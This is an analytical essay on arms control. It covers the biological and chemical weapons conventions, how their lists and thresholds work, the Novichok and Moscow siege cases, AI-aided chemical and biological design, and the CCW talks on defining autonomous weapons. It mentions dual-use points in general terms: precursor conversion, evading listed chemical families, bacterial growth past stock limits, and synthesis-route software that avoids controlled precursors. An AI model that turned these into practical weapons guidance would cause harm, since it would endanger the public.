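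In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and asked for an explanation. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. President Yeltsin conceded in 1992 that the military had been responsible, and American researchers who mapped the cases found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

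France had predicted this kind of trouble. It abstained when the General Assembly approved the treaty by 110 votes to none, and CBW Events' *November 2021 selections* (2021) records France's objection to "disarmament without control". A state that suspects a breach can consult the other party under Article V or complain under Article VI to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

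A Soviet veto would also have blocked an investigation of Sverdlovsk under the British draft, which is sometimes remembered as the stronger treaty that might have worked. The draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate an alleged attack without waiting for the Security Council. But Sverdlovsk involved secret production, and complaints about that still went to the Council, with the Secretary-General able to investigate only at its request.

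Soviet officials lied about their weapons programme. They never argued that Article I permitted it, whereas the Reagan administration did argue that the ABM Treaty permitted its work on lasers. No reading of "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" allows tonnes of weaponised smallpox, and a treaty that listed smallpox by name would have been just as easy to break in secret. The wording did make concealment easier, because a fermenter in a pharmaceutical plant is lawful on its face and Biopreparat could present its weapons work as civilian. This is a real weakness of a ban by purpose, but any rule that allowed vaccine production would have had the same weakness.

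The lack of verification explains more, but it was not an oversight. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors in its laboratories in 1971, so the alternative was probably no treaty. The United States had already given up its biological weapons before the negotiations succeeded, so the West did not disarm because it trusted the treaty.

Iraq provides better evidence of how the "types and in quantities" test can work when inspectors are allowed to check amounts. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not account for much of the rest, and in July 1995 it admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The inspectors had compared the amount with its stated purpose and asked Iraq to justify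 it, without needing to find a bomb. But they worked under a Security Council resolution imposed on a defeated country, outside the convention, as Tuzmukhamedov notes.

### Lists and thresholds in the protocol talks

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange data each year on laboratories, outbreaks and, later, past weapons programmes. The exchange is not legally binding, and for most of its history fewer than half the parties took part. In 1991 the parties set up an expert group, known as VEREX, to study verification. It examined 21 possible measures and concluded that none would be enough alone but that some combinations could help. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, a history printed with the treaty text, a special conference in September 1994 created an Ad Hoc Group to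 draft a legally binding instrument. The group started work in January 1995.

The group's mandate allowed it to consider lists of agents and threshold quantities where a particular measure needed them. The drafters of 1971 had avoided both tools.

Supporters wanted a list for administrative reasons. A purpose rule defines what a government must not do, but a laboratory manager can't use it to work out whether to file a declaration. An inspectorate cannot collect declarations from every hospital and brewery that grows microbes, so it needs some objective trigger, and work with a listed pathogen is an obvious one. Opponents feared that states would come to treat unlisted agents as permitted, and that a cheat would choose or engineer an agent that was not on the list. The negotiators largely met this objection by limiting the list to helping decide which facilities would have to declare their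 work, while Article I would still ban unlisted agents.

Delegations disagreed more deeply about thresholds. Russia wanted them as objective criteria, so that inspectors could not arbitrarily call a culture a breach. Western delegations replied that a state could then hold a weapon agent up to the limit and claim to be in compliance. Stock limits are also weak against bacteria because, unlike nerve agents, bacteria reproduce. One gram becomes roughly a tonne after 20 doublings (2²⁰ is about a million), which takes less than a day at one doubling an hour if food and space are unlimited. Real production is slower, but a state could stay under almost any limit until it decided to arm.

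The opponents had the better argument. A vaccine plant may need far more of an agent than a small weapons laboratory, so a threshold low enough to catch the laboratory would also catch the plant. Inspectors can still learn from the quantity at a site, as they did in Iraq, but only by comparing it with the work declared there.

By June 2001 the treaty had 143 parties and the group was in its seventh year (Sims 2001, *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC*). In March its Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had circulated a compromise text to replace a draft still full of disputed passages. His text combined annual declarations, visits to some of the declared sites, and investigations when a party suspected a breach. A new organisation would carry them out.

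On 25 July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and the approach behind it. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter cheats, while putting defence and commercial secrets at risk. He was partly right about verification, because a small weapons programme can fit in an ordinary, undeclared building, and visits arranged with the host would be much less intrusive than the inspections in Iraq. Supporters had the more modest aim of making a government less sure that it could hide a programme. *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (2001) argued that if Washington feared such mild visits would expose its own biodefence work, a cheat would have reason to fear them too.

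That biodefence work became public in September 2001, when The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agent, to study the threat. American officials considered the work protective, but the convention's exception for protective purposes appears only in the paragraph on agents, not in the one on weapons. The government's defence, that a bomblet built for research is not "designed" for hostile purposes, is tenable, though Washington would hardly have accepted it from Moscow.

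The United States had claimed that the biological treaty was unverifiable since before the Bush administration. Robinson reports that during the chemical weapons talks, the United States opposed Britain's proposal to add botulinum toxin to the chemical treaty's schedules, and that one of its main private arguments was that listing the toxin might undermine that claim.

Other governments also had objections. Several developing countries, notably Iran, wanted to end the export controls that Western states applied to other parties to the convention, and delegations still disagreed over how far visits should go. Even so, most of the group seemed ready to work from the chairman's text, but the talks required consensus, so one refusal stopped them. On the last day of the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The conference suspended itself for a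 year, and the group has not met since.

### The Working Group and AI-aided biology

The 2022 review conference agreed on little beyond creating a Working Group to strengthen the convention. The group's mandate included compliance, verification and possible legally binding measures. Dando and Whitby (2025), who took part in the 1990s effort from outside government, thought rapid progress unlikely but hoped states could take up the task again.

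*Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by the American non-profit NTI, reports on the group's August 2026 session. Delegates moved closer to agreement on a standing mechanism to review science and technology, including how often it would report. They remained divided over transfer controls, much as they had been in 2001, and had only five negotiating days left.

Those began on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* describes the aim as an agreed report for the 2027 review conference, with recommendations on the science mechanism, cooperation and a path towards verification. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and advances in biotechnology were making biology's destructive power easier to obtain. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)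 reports that he also said the convention still lacks a permanent body to assess science, a dedicated mechanism for cooperation and any means of verifying compliance.

Article I already covers a pathogen or toxin that an AI system helped to design, because it applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". The 2006 reading also extends it to fields outside biology. The AI system itself is harder to classify. A model that can suggest changes to a virus is neither an agent nor a toxin, and calling it equipment "designed to use such agents" is a stretch. A government that used the model to design a weapon would break its promise not to develop such weapons, but a company could release the same model for drug research without breaching the convention. Article IV would still oblige the company's government to take any necessary measures to stop people within its territory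 from making the weapons.

The treaty leaves each state to decide what those measures are. A science body could give the parties a shared assessment of which AI tools make a practical difference, though it could not establish what a particular laboratory was using them for. The review conferences are badly placed to supply such an assessment because they meet only every five years or so.

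## The Chemical Weapons Convention and its amendable lists

In the 1990s, negotiators on biological weapons argued over whether lists and quantities could be combined with a ban by purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in Paris in January 1993, already did both. Its drafters took the ban by purpose from the biological treaty and added three schedules of named chemicals, so that factory managers would know what to declare and inspectors what to look for. They also went further than the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned only use, and set up a permanent inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties.

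### What the convention bans and what it lists

Article II defines all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless a state intends them for a permitted purpose and holds "types and quantities" consistent with that purpose. A toxic chemical is one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, whatever its origin or method of production. The definition does not include harm to plants, so it does not cover a herbicide that harms only crops.

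The biological treaty left "peaceful purposes" undefined, but the Chemical Weapons Convention lists four groups of permitted purposes: peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The last phrase later led to the treaty's longest argument over wording.

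According to the treaty text, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, VX and mustard gas. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 lists bulk industrial chemicals that armies have used or could use as weapons, including phosgene, which filled shells in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

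The amount that triggers a declaration or a routine inspection rises with a chemical's commercial importance.

| Category | A site must declare above (per year) | Routine inspections begin above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams, or any amount made for protective purposes | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
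| Schedule 2, precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes at a plant making one with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The convention also limits each country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, which it may hold only for research, medicine or protection. Inspections extend to unlisted chemicals too, as the last row shows. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, notes that these "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals" are covered. The drafters included them because a plant that makes pesticides containing phosphorus has much of the equipment needed to make nerve agents.

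Thiodiglycol shows how the ban relates to the lists. Ink makers use it as a solvent, but Schedule 2 lists it as a precursor because a single reaction turns it into mustard gas. A factory may lawfully make 50 tonnes a year for ink, but must declare the production and accept inspectors. A workshop that makes 500 kilograms for ink is below the declaration threshold and need not declare anything. If it makes the same amount for mustard gas, the Schedule 2 rules still don't require a declaration, but the thiodiglycol is a chemical weapon even if no shell has been built to hold it.

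Chlorine, the gas that Germany released at Ypres in 1915, is not in any schedule. Water companies use far too much of it for declarations to be useful. OPCW investigators nevertheless concluded that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine cylinders on towns during the civil war. The parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 without having to add chlorine to a schedule first.

### Two ways to amend the treaty

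The convention's articles are very hard to amend. Under Article XV, a third of the parties must support holding an amendment conference. There the proposal needs votes from a majority of all parties (currently 97), and it fails if any party votes against it. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change before it takes effect.

There is a faster route for changing the schedules and technical or administrative provisions elsewhere in the annexes. Any party can send a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate its consequences. The 41-member Executive Council must make a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved. It normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. An uncontested proposal that used every day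 allowed would take about a year (90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days).

If a government objects, the proposal goes to the annual conference of all the parties, which can approve it by a two-thirds majority of those voting if it cannot reach consensus. One government can therefore delay a change to the lists but not veto it. Unlike an amendment to the biological convention, an approved change binds every party without ratification, including any that voted against it.

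The parties have rarely used this route. A 1999 change removed a 30-day notice period for shipping tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison in Schedule 1 that hospitals and laboratories use in diagnostic tests. A 2005 change let states that joined late, chiefly Libya, convert former weapons plants to peaceful production. The schedules themselves did not change until 2020.

The treaty also provides for a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and advise the Director-General. The Director-General can set up temporary working groups on the Board's recommendation, and *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024) lists past ones on biotoxins, verification and the convergence of chemistry with biology. The Board also reports to the review conference held every five years. But only states can propose changes to the schedules, and the Board depends on open literature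 and whatever governments choose to tell it. Both limits were important in the case of the Novichoks.

### Novichoks before 2018

Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks from the 1970s, in a secret programme that continued while diplomats were negotiating the convention. One of the chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in the Moscow press in 1992 and published chemical structures in a memoir in 2008. No government then proposed adding the agents to the schedules. A leaked American cable from 2009 instructed diplomats to avoid discussing the book. In its report for the 2013 review conference, the Scientific Advisory Board mentioned Mirzayanov's account and said it had too little information to comment on the agents' existence or properties.

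Governments had a reasonable motive for staying silent, because the schedules are public and listing a chemical reveals that its structure works as a weapon. But as long as the chemicals were unlisted, a facility holding small amounts did not have to declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals, and the one-tonne ceiling did not apply.

The lists already covered some Novichoks, however. One entry in Schedule 2 includes almost any chemical in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to a single methyl, ethyl or propyl group and no other carbon. The Novichoks that fit this description were, oddly, classed as precursors. A-234, the agent that specialists usually identify with the Salisbury attack, does not fit because its carbon groups are attached to the phosphorus through oxygen and nitrogen atoms.

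All of them were illegal as weapons from the day the convention entered into force. Article II also counts a plant as a weapons production facility if it makes any unlisted chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no peaceful use above one tonne a year, unless the plant's capacity is below one tonne.

### Salisbury and the rival proposals

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed on a bench in Salisbury, in southern England. Both survived. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok and blamed the Russian state. OPCW laboratories confirmed the chemical's identity in April. A man in nearby Amesbury later found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who died in July. Russia denied any involvement and denied having had a programme of that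 name, but it did not argue that an unlisted agent was lawful.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. The Executive Council recommended this 90 days later, on 14 January 2019. Russia objected, so the decision moved to the conference. It had proposed its own list of five groups of chemicals in November 2018. The list overlapped with the Western families but also included carbamates, a different type of nerve agent that the US Army had studied. In February, the Council did not agree to recommend the Russian list. Russia then dropped one group that other governments did not accept as meeting the criteria for Schedule 1.

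The bargaining ended in a trade, and the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

| New entry in Schedule 1 | What it covers | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | A family of Novichoks with carbon or hydrogen bonded to the phosphorus | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States |
| 14 | A family that includes A-234 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States |
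| 15 | One further Novichok | Russia |
| 16 | Two families of carbamates | Russia |

The family entries are very broad. Entry 13 describes a fixed core with positions where a chemist can attach carbon chains of up to ten atoms. Straight chains alone give eleven options at one position, at least ten at another and 55 possible pairs at a third, or more than 6,000 chemicals in a single entry. Branched chains and rings add many more. Schedule 1 had used the same technique since 1993 for sarin and VX, which protects the list against someone evading it by slightly changing a chemical.

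On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent in his blood and urine that was similar in structure to entries 14 and 15 but was not in the schedules. The German government called it a Novichok. Nobody has shown that its makers chose that structure to avoid the list, and they may have made it years before the new entries were added. Either way, its absence from the schedules did not affect whether using it was lawful.

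Listing the Novichoks had more modest benefits. States must now declare any facility that makes them for protective research, and must not transfer them to countries outside the convention. The two attacks used amounts far too small for these rules to expose. A few drops are enough to kill one person, whereas the quantity thresholds were designed to reveal an army's preparations for war.

### "Law enforcement including domestic riot control"

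The drafters had to let police use tear gas. The convention defines a riot control agent as an unscheduled chemical that rapidly produces irritation or disabling effects which disappear soon after exposure ends, and forbids its use "as a method of warfare". It permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", but does not define law enforcement, and the word "including" suggests that riot control is only one part of it. Some governments wanted that latitude. American states, for instance, executed prisoners by lethal injection, an official use of toxic chemicals unrelated to riots.

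On 23 October 2002, about 40 Chechen gunmen took more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. After three days, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into the building and stormed it. They killed the gunmen, but about 130 hostages died, nearly all from the aerosol. The health minister said the aerosol was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid painkiller, but did not name the compound. British government chemists later found two relatives of fentanyl, carfentanil and remifentanil, in samples from survivors.

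About one in seven hostages died, so the chemical clearly did not behave like a riot control agent. The dose that makes someone unconscious also slows breathing, and in a large hall some people inhale much more than others. Lynn Klotz and two colleagues estimated in 2003 that an agent whose lethal dose was 1,000 times its incapacitating dose, a better margin than any known anaesthetic had, would still kill about a tenth of the people exposed in realistic use. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that Russia's decision to use the gas did not violate the right to life, but that its poor planning of the rescue and medical care did. The court was applying a human rights treaty and did not decide what the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed.

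Under the broad reading of the convention, freeing hostages is law enforcement, so a state may use any toxic chemical outside Schedule 1 for it, in suitable types and quantities. The ordinary meaning of "including" supports this. Defenders of the narrow reading argued that the only toxic chemicals police may use against people are riot control agents. Their best textual evidence is Article III, which requires each state to declare the riot control agents it holds. Under the broad reading, a government would have to declare its tear gas to the OPCW but could keep an undeclared stock of aerosol opioids for its police, which would be a strange result for a disarmament treaty. Defenders of the narrow reading also worried that such a stock, with trained users and tested spraying equipment, would be ready for use in war.

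The schedules could not settle whether police could use fentanyl and its relatives. Listing these drugs in Schedule 1 would have disrupted medicine, because hospitals and vets use them. Listing them in Schedule 2 would have added declarations without settling what police could do. The first review conference, held six months after the siege, avoided the subject. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross kept raising it, and from the mid-2010s Australia gathered support for a statement limited to chemicals that act on the central nervous system and are sprayed as an aerosol.

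The conference adopted that statement on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. It records the understanding that using such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. By covering only aerosols, the decision left out lethal injection and tranquilliser darts. It does not ban research or require states to declare stocks.

Russia and China voted against, and it is doubtful that the decision binds them. The votes in favour easily exceeded two-thirds of those cast, but came from fewer than half of the parties. Under the Vienna Convention, a later interpretation counts if the parties agree on it, and ten had just voted against this one. The biological review conferences adopted their interpretations of Article I by consensus, so they don't have this weakness. Changes to the schedules, such as the Novichok decision, don't have it either,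 because Article XV lets a two-thirds vote add a chemical for every party, including those that voted against. No article gives the same force to a vote on what "law enforcement" means. The decision, which took 19 years to obtain, still makes another use like the one in Moscow harder to defend politically.

### AI-aided chemical design

In 2022 researchers at a small American drug company reported changing the settings of an AI model that normally avoids toxic molecules. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including VX and some unknown compounds. The researchers did not make any of them. A prediction of toxicity does not show whether a chemist could make the substance, whether it would survive storage or whether anyone could disperse it.

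The OPCW has moved quickly to study such tools. It convened ten outside experts in April 2024, and its Scientific Advisory Board recommended a working group on AI the following month. The Director-General accepted the recommendation in OPCW (2024). In October 2024, Morocco and the OPCW held a conference in Rabat with 190 participants. The working group had 15 members. OPCW (2025) records that its one-year mandate began on 1 January 2025.

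Its March 2026 report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes one risk from retrosynthesis software, which works backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients and a sequence of reactions. Making a nerve agent used to require years of practical experience, and these programs can replace part of it by suggesting routes, reagents and conditions. Some vendors do little or nothing to check who their users are. The group also examined cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. A customer may never buy or touch a precursor, so authorities who watch purchases of chemicals and equipment would see only part of the activity.

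These developments strain the verification system more than the ban. A program that finds a route to sarin through unlisted ingredients makes the precursor lists less useful, and a laboratory making a few grams at a time stays far below most thresholds. Sarin made either way for a weapon is still illegal, as is any new molecule made for the same purpose.

The OPCW expert group made 16 recommendations, none of which would change the schedules. It wants the organisation to keep a register of companies selling synthesis software, draw up warning signs of misuse such as unusual queries, hire data scientists and use AI to process declarations. It also suggests using AI to map chemicals related to known warfare agents and find synthesis routes that avoid controlled precursors. This could show governments where the lists are weak before anyone exploits the gaps, but it would also produce a catalogue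 that is dangerous to publish, the same problem that kept governments quiet about Novichoks.

The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and that any one-off assessment would eventually become inadequate. The group's own mandate had already ended when the report came out. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), a study of five security agreements, similarly concludes that institutions need their own technical experts to keep up with a changing technology. The chemical convention meets that standard better than the biological one, which has no permanent scientific body. But the Novichok record suggests that lack of expertise was not the main problem, because several governments knew about the agents long before the Board could say anything useful.

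### How fast the lists can change

The Western Novichok proposal took 600 days from submission to legal effect, against about 360 for an uncontested one. Both are slow compared with software that can propose thousands of molecules overnight. But twelve years passed between Mirzayanov's memoir and the new entries, and a faster procedure would have cut only months from that, because nobody submitted a proposal for the first ten years. Governments decided that publishing the structures was worth it only after an attack in an English city.

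A list also doesn't need to include every agent a computer predicts. Listing a chemical is useful when someone might produce it at a site inspectors could visit, or ship it across a border where customs officers could stop it. Most hypothetical molecules will never meet that condition, and the broad family entries already cover many variations on known agents. The remaining gap is a new type of agent made secretly in small amounts. There the convention relies on challenge inspections, which, according to Wasil and colleagues, can take place within 12 hours of notification and which the host cannot refuse. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years, a period that included the Salisbury attack and the war in Syria.

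## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

A laboratory can identify sarin, but an inspector who examines a drone may not be able to tell whether it chooses its own targets, because that can depend on a software setting. Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is until September 2026, when they adopted a common description in a non-binding report.

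### Consensus and the problem of definition

The CCW is the framework treaty that includes the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Its other protocols include ones on landmines and incendiary weapons, and each state chooses which to join. The 128 parties can therefore add rules on a new weapon without reopening the old ones, but they decide by consensus, so any one party can block a proposal.

According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), one of the most prominent criticisms of the talks is that this rule has let some participants block progress. But a protocol on autonomous weapons would achieve little if the states that build them stayed out, and those states probably take part because other states can't outvote them.

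In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). They endorsed a set of guiding principles in 2019, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records, but still had no definition of these weapons. Governments had been using very different definitions. The US Defense Department's covered any weapon that, once activated, could select and engage targets without further human intervention. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence limited the term to systems that could understand a commander's broader intent. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, finds the American definition more realistic, but cites the scholar Heather Roff's objection that "select" and "engage" are themselves open to interpretation.

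Whether existing weapons counted as autonomous depended on which definition the talks adopted. By 2015 at least 30 countries had defences that could fire automatically at incoming missiles or rockets under human supervision, because people could not approve each shot in time. These defences counted as autonomous under the American definition, but no existing weapon did under the British one. States that wanted a ban could not settle its scope without knowing which weapons counted, but states that already had such weapons did not want to say which ones counted until they knew what the rules would require.

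In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let delegates keep drafting provisions without deciding whether these would ever become law. The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch. He wrote a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on.

### From "functionally integrated" to "operating together"

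The 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits the description if a person set the target's parameters, or if a particular attack damages a building and kills nobody. A final clause leaves the description open to later modification and to "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

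That clause made it easier for governments to accept wording they were unsure about. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, records the debate of 31 August 2026. Pakistan's delegate argued that the description did not have to be watertight, since no arms control instrument under the convention had begun with a perfect one. Norway's delegate found the clause reassuring but warned that "once a ceiling has been set, it is hard to change", and preferred to start with a broad description and narrow it later. The December draft of the clause had mentioned only exclusions, but by the time of the debate it also mentioned including further systems. Under a consensus rule, however, one state can block a change in either direction, so the first agreed wording is likely to last.

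The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes weapons and technological components "operating together" in a combination that "is capable of" performing the three tasks.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the parts | "Functionally integrated combination" | "Functionally integrated technological components" | "Operating together" |
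| Test of autonomy | What the system "can" do | What the system "can" do | What the system "is capable of" doing |
| Loss of life | Not mentioned in the main sentence | Not mentioned in the main sentence | The system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Human choice that takes a system outside the description | None stated | Choice of the specific target or group of targets | Choice of the specific target or specific group of targets |

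The phrase "functionally integrated" failed because delegations wanted different things from it. Russia wanted to cover weapons whose sensors, command equipment and launchers are in separate units. Israel feared that the phrase would cover outside sources of information that a weapon relies on, and suggested "integral" components. The United States proposed "integrated functions". The wording "operating together" made it unnecessary to choose between these positions.

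The United States, Russia, India and Israel also wanted the main sentence to mention lethality, since the group's mandate covers lethal weapons. Norway objected that a test based on deaths would leave a weapon's status unknown until someone had fired it. The compromise applies the phrase "is capable of" to loss of life. In den Bosch put this reading on record shortly before adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. A weapon that can kill is therefore covered even when an army uses it to destroy an empty truck.

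Israel, India and China wanted the description to refer to what a weapon was designed to do, as states had done for blinding lasers. Norway's delegate called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove", since engineers design most weapons to produce a physical effect and not specifically to kill people. India conceded that a similar phrase in the protocol on incendiary weapons, "primarily designed to", had led to differing views. The chair recorded that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design or primary function.

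A capability test suits these weapons better than a design test, because engineers may build target-recognition software to advise an operator and an army may later let it fire by itself. But a capability test requires somebody to establish what the weapon can do, and a software update can change that.

### A missile-defence battery

A missile-defence battery has a radar, a computer and launchers. In automatic mode, the crew sets criteria such as speed and direction of approach, and the computer determines which incoming objects meet them and fires. The December draft covers this battery because its parts are functionally integrated and it performs all three tasks. The crew's choice of criteria does not change this.

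The September wording also covers most such batteries. An interceptor that destroys a missile may kill nobody, but many interceptors can also hit crewed aircraft. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen. The wording covers batteries that can do this even though their makers intended them for use against missiles.

Since June 2026 the description has excluded a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target. The same battery is therefore outside the description while an operator chooses each incoming missile to target, and inside it once the operator switches to automatic. "Capable of" refers to a property of the equipment, but the exclusion depends on how the crew is using it. The exclusion has to take precedence over that wording, or it would have no effect. An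 inspector could therefore examine every component and still not know whether the description applied.

China worried that the wording might cover ordinary missiles. Norway replied that including existing close-in defences would do no harm, because they raise few concerns about human control and the description prohibits nothing. Norway's argument is convincing for a non-binding report, but it would be less convincing for a treaty, where states would have to test any weapon that fit the description and limit its use.

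The exclusion for a "group of targets" caused more trouble. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that someone could read the phrase to include a whole class, such as all tanks. An operator could then launch a weapon against "tanks", let it choose which ones to strike, and claim to have determined the group. Pakistan's delegate called a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area the "paradigm case" of what the talks were about. In den Bosch kept the phrase but stated for the record that it means a grouping the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category from which the system makes its own choice.

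This assurance resembles the one Viktor Karpov gave about "future components" during the ABM talks, but Karpov's survived only in secret American records, while the chair gave his in a formal session with a public transcript. The chair's assurance is still not part of the paragraph it explains, so the drafters of any later protocol would be safer putting it in the text.

Brazil raised the harder case of a loitering munition that an operator sends after one specific vehicle and that may search for hours or days. The exclusion applies because the operator has chosen the target, but the vehicle may be parked beside a school by the time the munition strikes. Brazil proposed applying the exclusion only when personnel had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Israel answered, according to another United Nations transcript, that the critical human judgement comes when personnel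 choose the target. The chair did not mention timing when he recorded the understandings on paragraph 25. Brazil's concern seems well founded, because an attack that was lawful at launch can become unlawful if civilians arrive.

### A network whose parts change roles

The same machine can serve as the sensor in one strike and the weapon in the next. For example, a drone might photograph a vehicle, software on a distant server might classify it as a tank, and a separate launcher might fire. For the next target, the launcher's own camera might make the identification and the drone might carry out the strike.

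Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, considers such networks in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Sari argues that "functional integration" suggested a component counted as part of the system only if the weapon needed it to operate. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station would not count. Parts can "operate together" much more loosely. In a network, the combination of parts that makes up the weapon system may change with the circumstances, and it may not be possible to determine it in advance.

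In den Bosch had told the group that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" as the old one while avoiding terms that delegations might understand differently. He is right about the missile battery, since its makers built the parts to work as a unit, but Sari has the better argument about the network. Under the December wording, a government could say that the drone and the launcher were separate weapons because neither needed the other. The September wording makes that defence harder, but leaves it unclear which parts belong to the weapon.

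Sari also objects that "capable of" widens the description, because a sensor may fall within it merely for being able to contribute to an attack. This objection is less persuasive, because the December draft already applied to whatever "can" identify, select and engage a target, and in both versions the combination must have that ability, not each component.

This still creates a legal problem. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. Sari points out that they might have to review equipment that is not a weapon. A reviewer also needs to know what the weapon consists of, which in this network changes from one target to the next. An army could perhaps review the software that assigns the roles and permit only certain pairings, but it would then have to test many combinations.

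The description no longer covers the network if a person approves each target that the software recommends, even if that person has only a few seconds to decide and nearly always agrees. It could therefore cover one army's system but not another's that uses almost the same software. SIPRI notes that the rolling text would not cover AI systems that only advise on targets, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

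### Rules for weapons that nobody can fully predict

The drafters could not predict how autonomous weapons would behave in every battle, so the December draft prohibits the use of a weapon whose "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the clause as putting into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

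The ban contains no number or list that could go out of date, and whether it applies depends on the circumstances. A munition that homes in on warships might meet the test on the open sea and fail it in a busy harbour. A commander who does not know what a weapon will do is not allowed to use it, even if it might turn out to be harmless. Uncertainty therefore counts against the user, much as the Biological Weapons Convention requires the holder of a germ to justify having it.

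The clause does not specify how confident the user must be. If a weapon makes no identification errors in 1,000 independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at the 95 per cent confidence level (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05). That figure holds only if battle conditions resemble those in the trials. The army using the weapon makes the judgement, and the draft provides for no outside check.

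The ban appears to have survived into the final report. It was paragraph 32 of the July draft, and it was not among the paragraphs In den Bosch set aside for further bargaining on 3 September. On the final day, Turkey still cited a paragraph 32 among the provisions with mandatory wording.

The December draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating what this meant in September 2025. The ambiguity was useful because three delegations with different concerns could all accept a level of control that depended on the context. Cuba wanted "meaningful human control" throughout a weapon's life, while Turkey wanted it understood that a person need not constantly and directly control the weapon. Another delegation, in a United Nations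 transcript, gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human probably could not intervene meaningfully.

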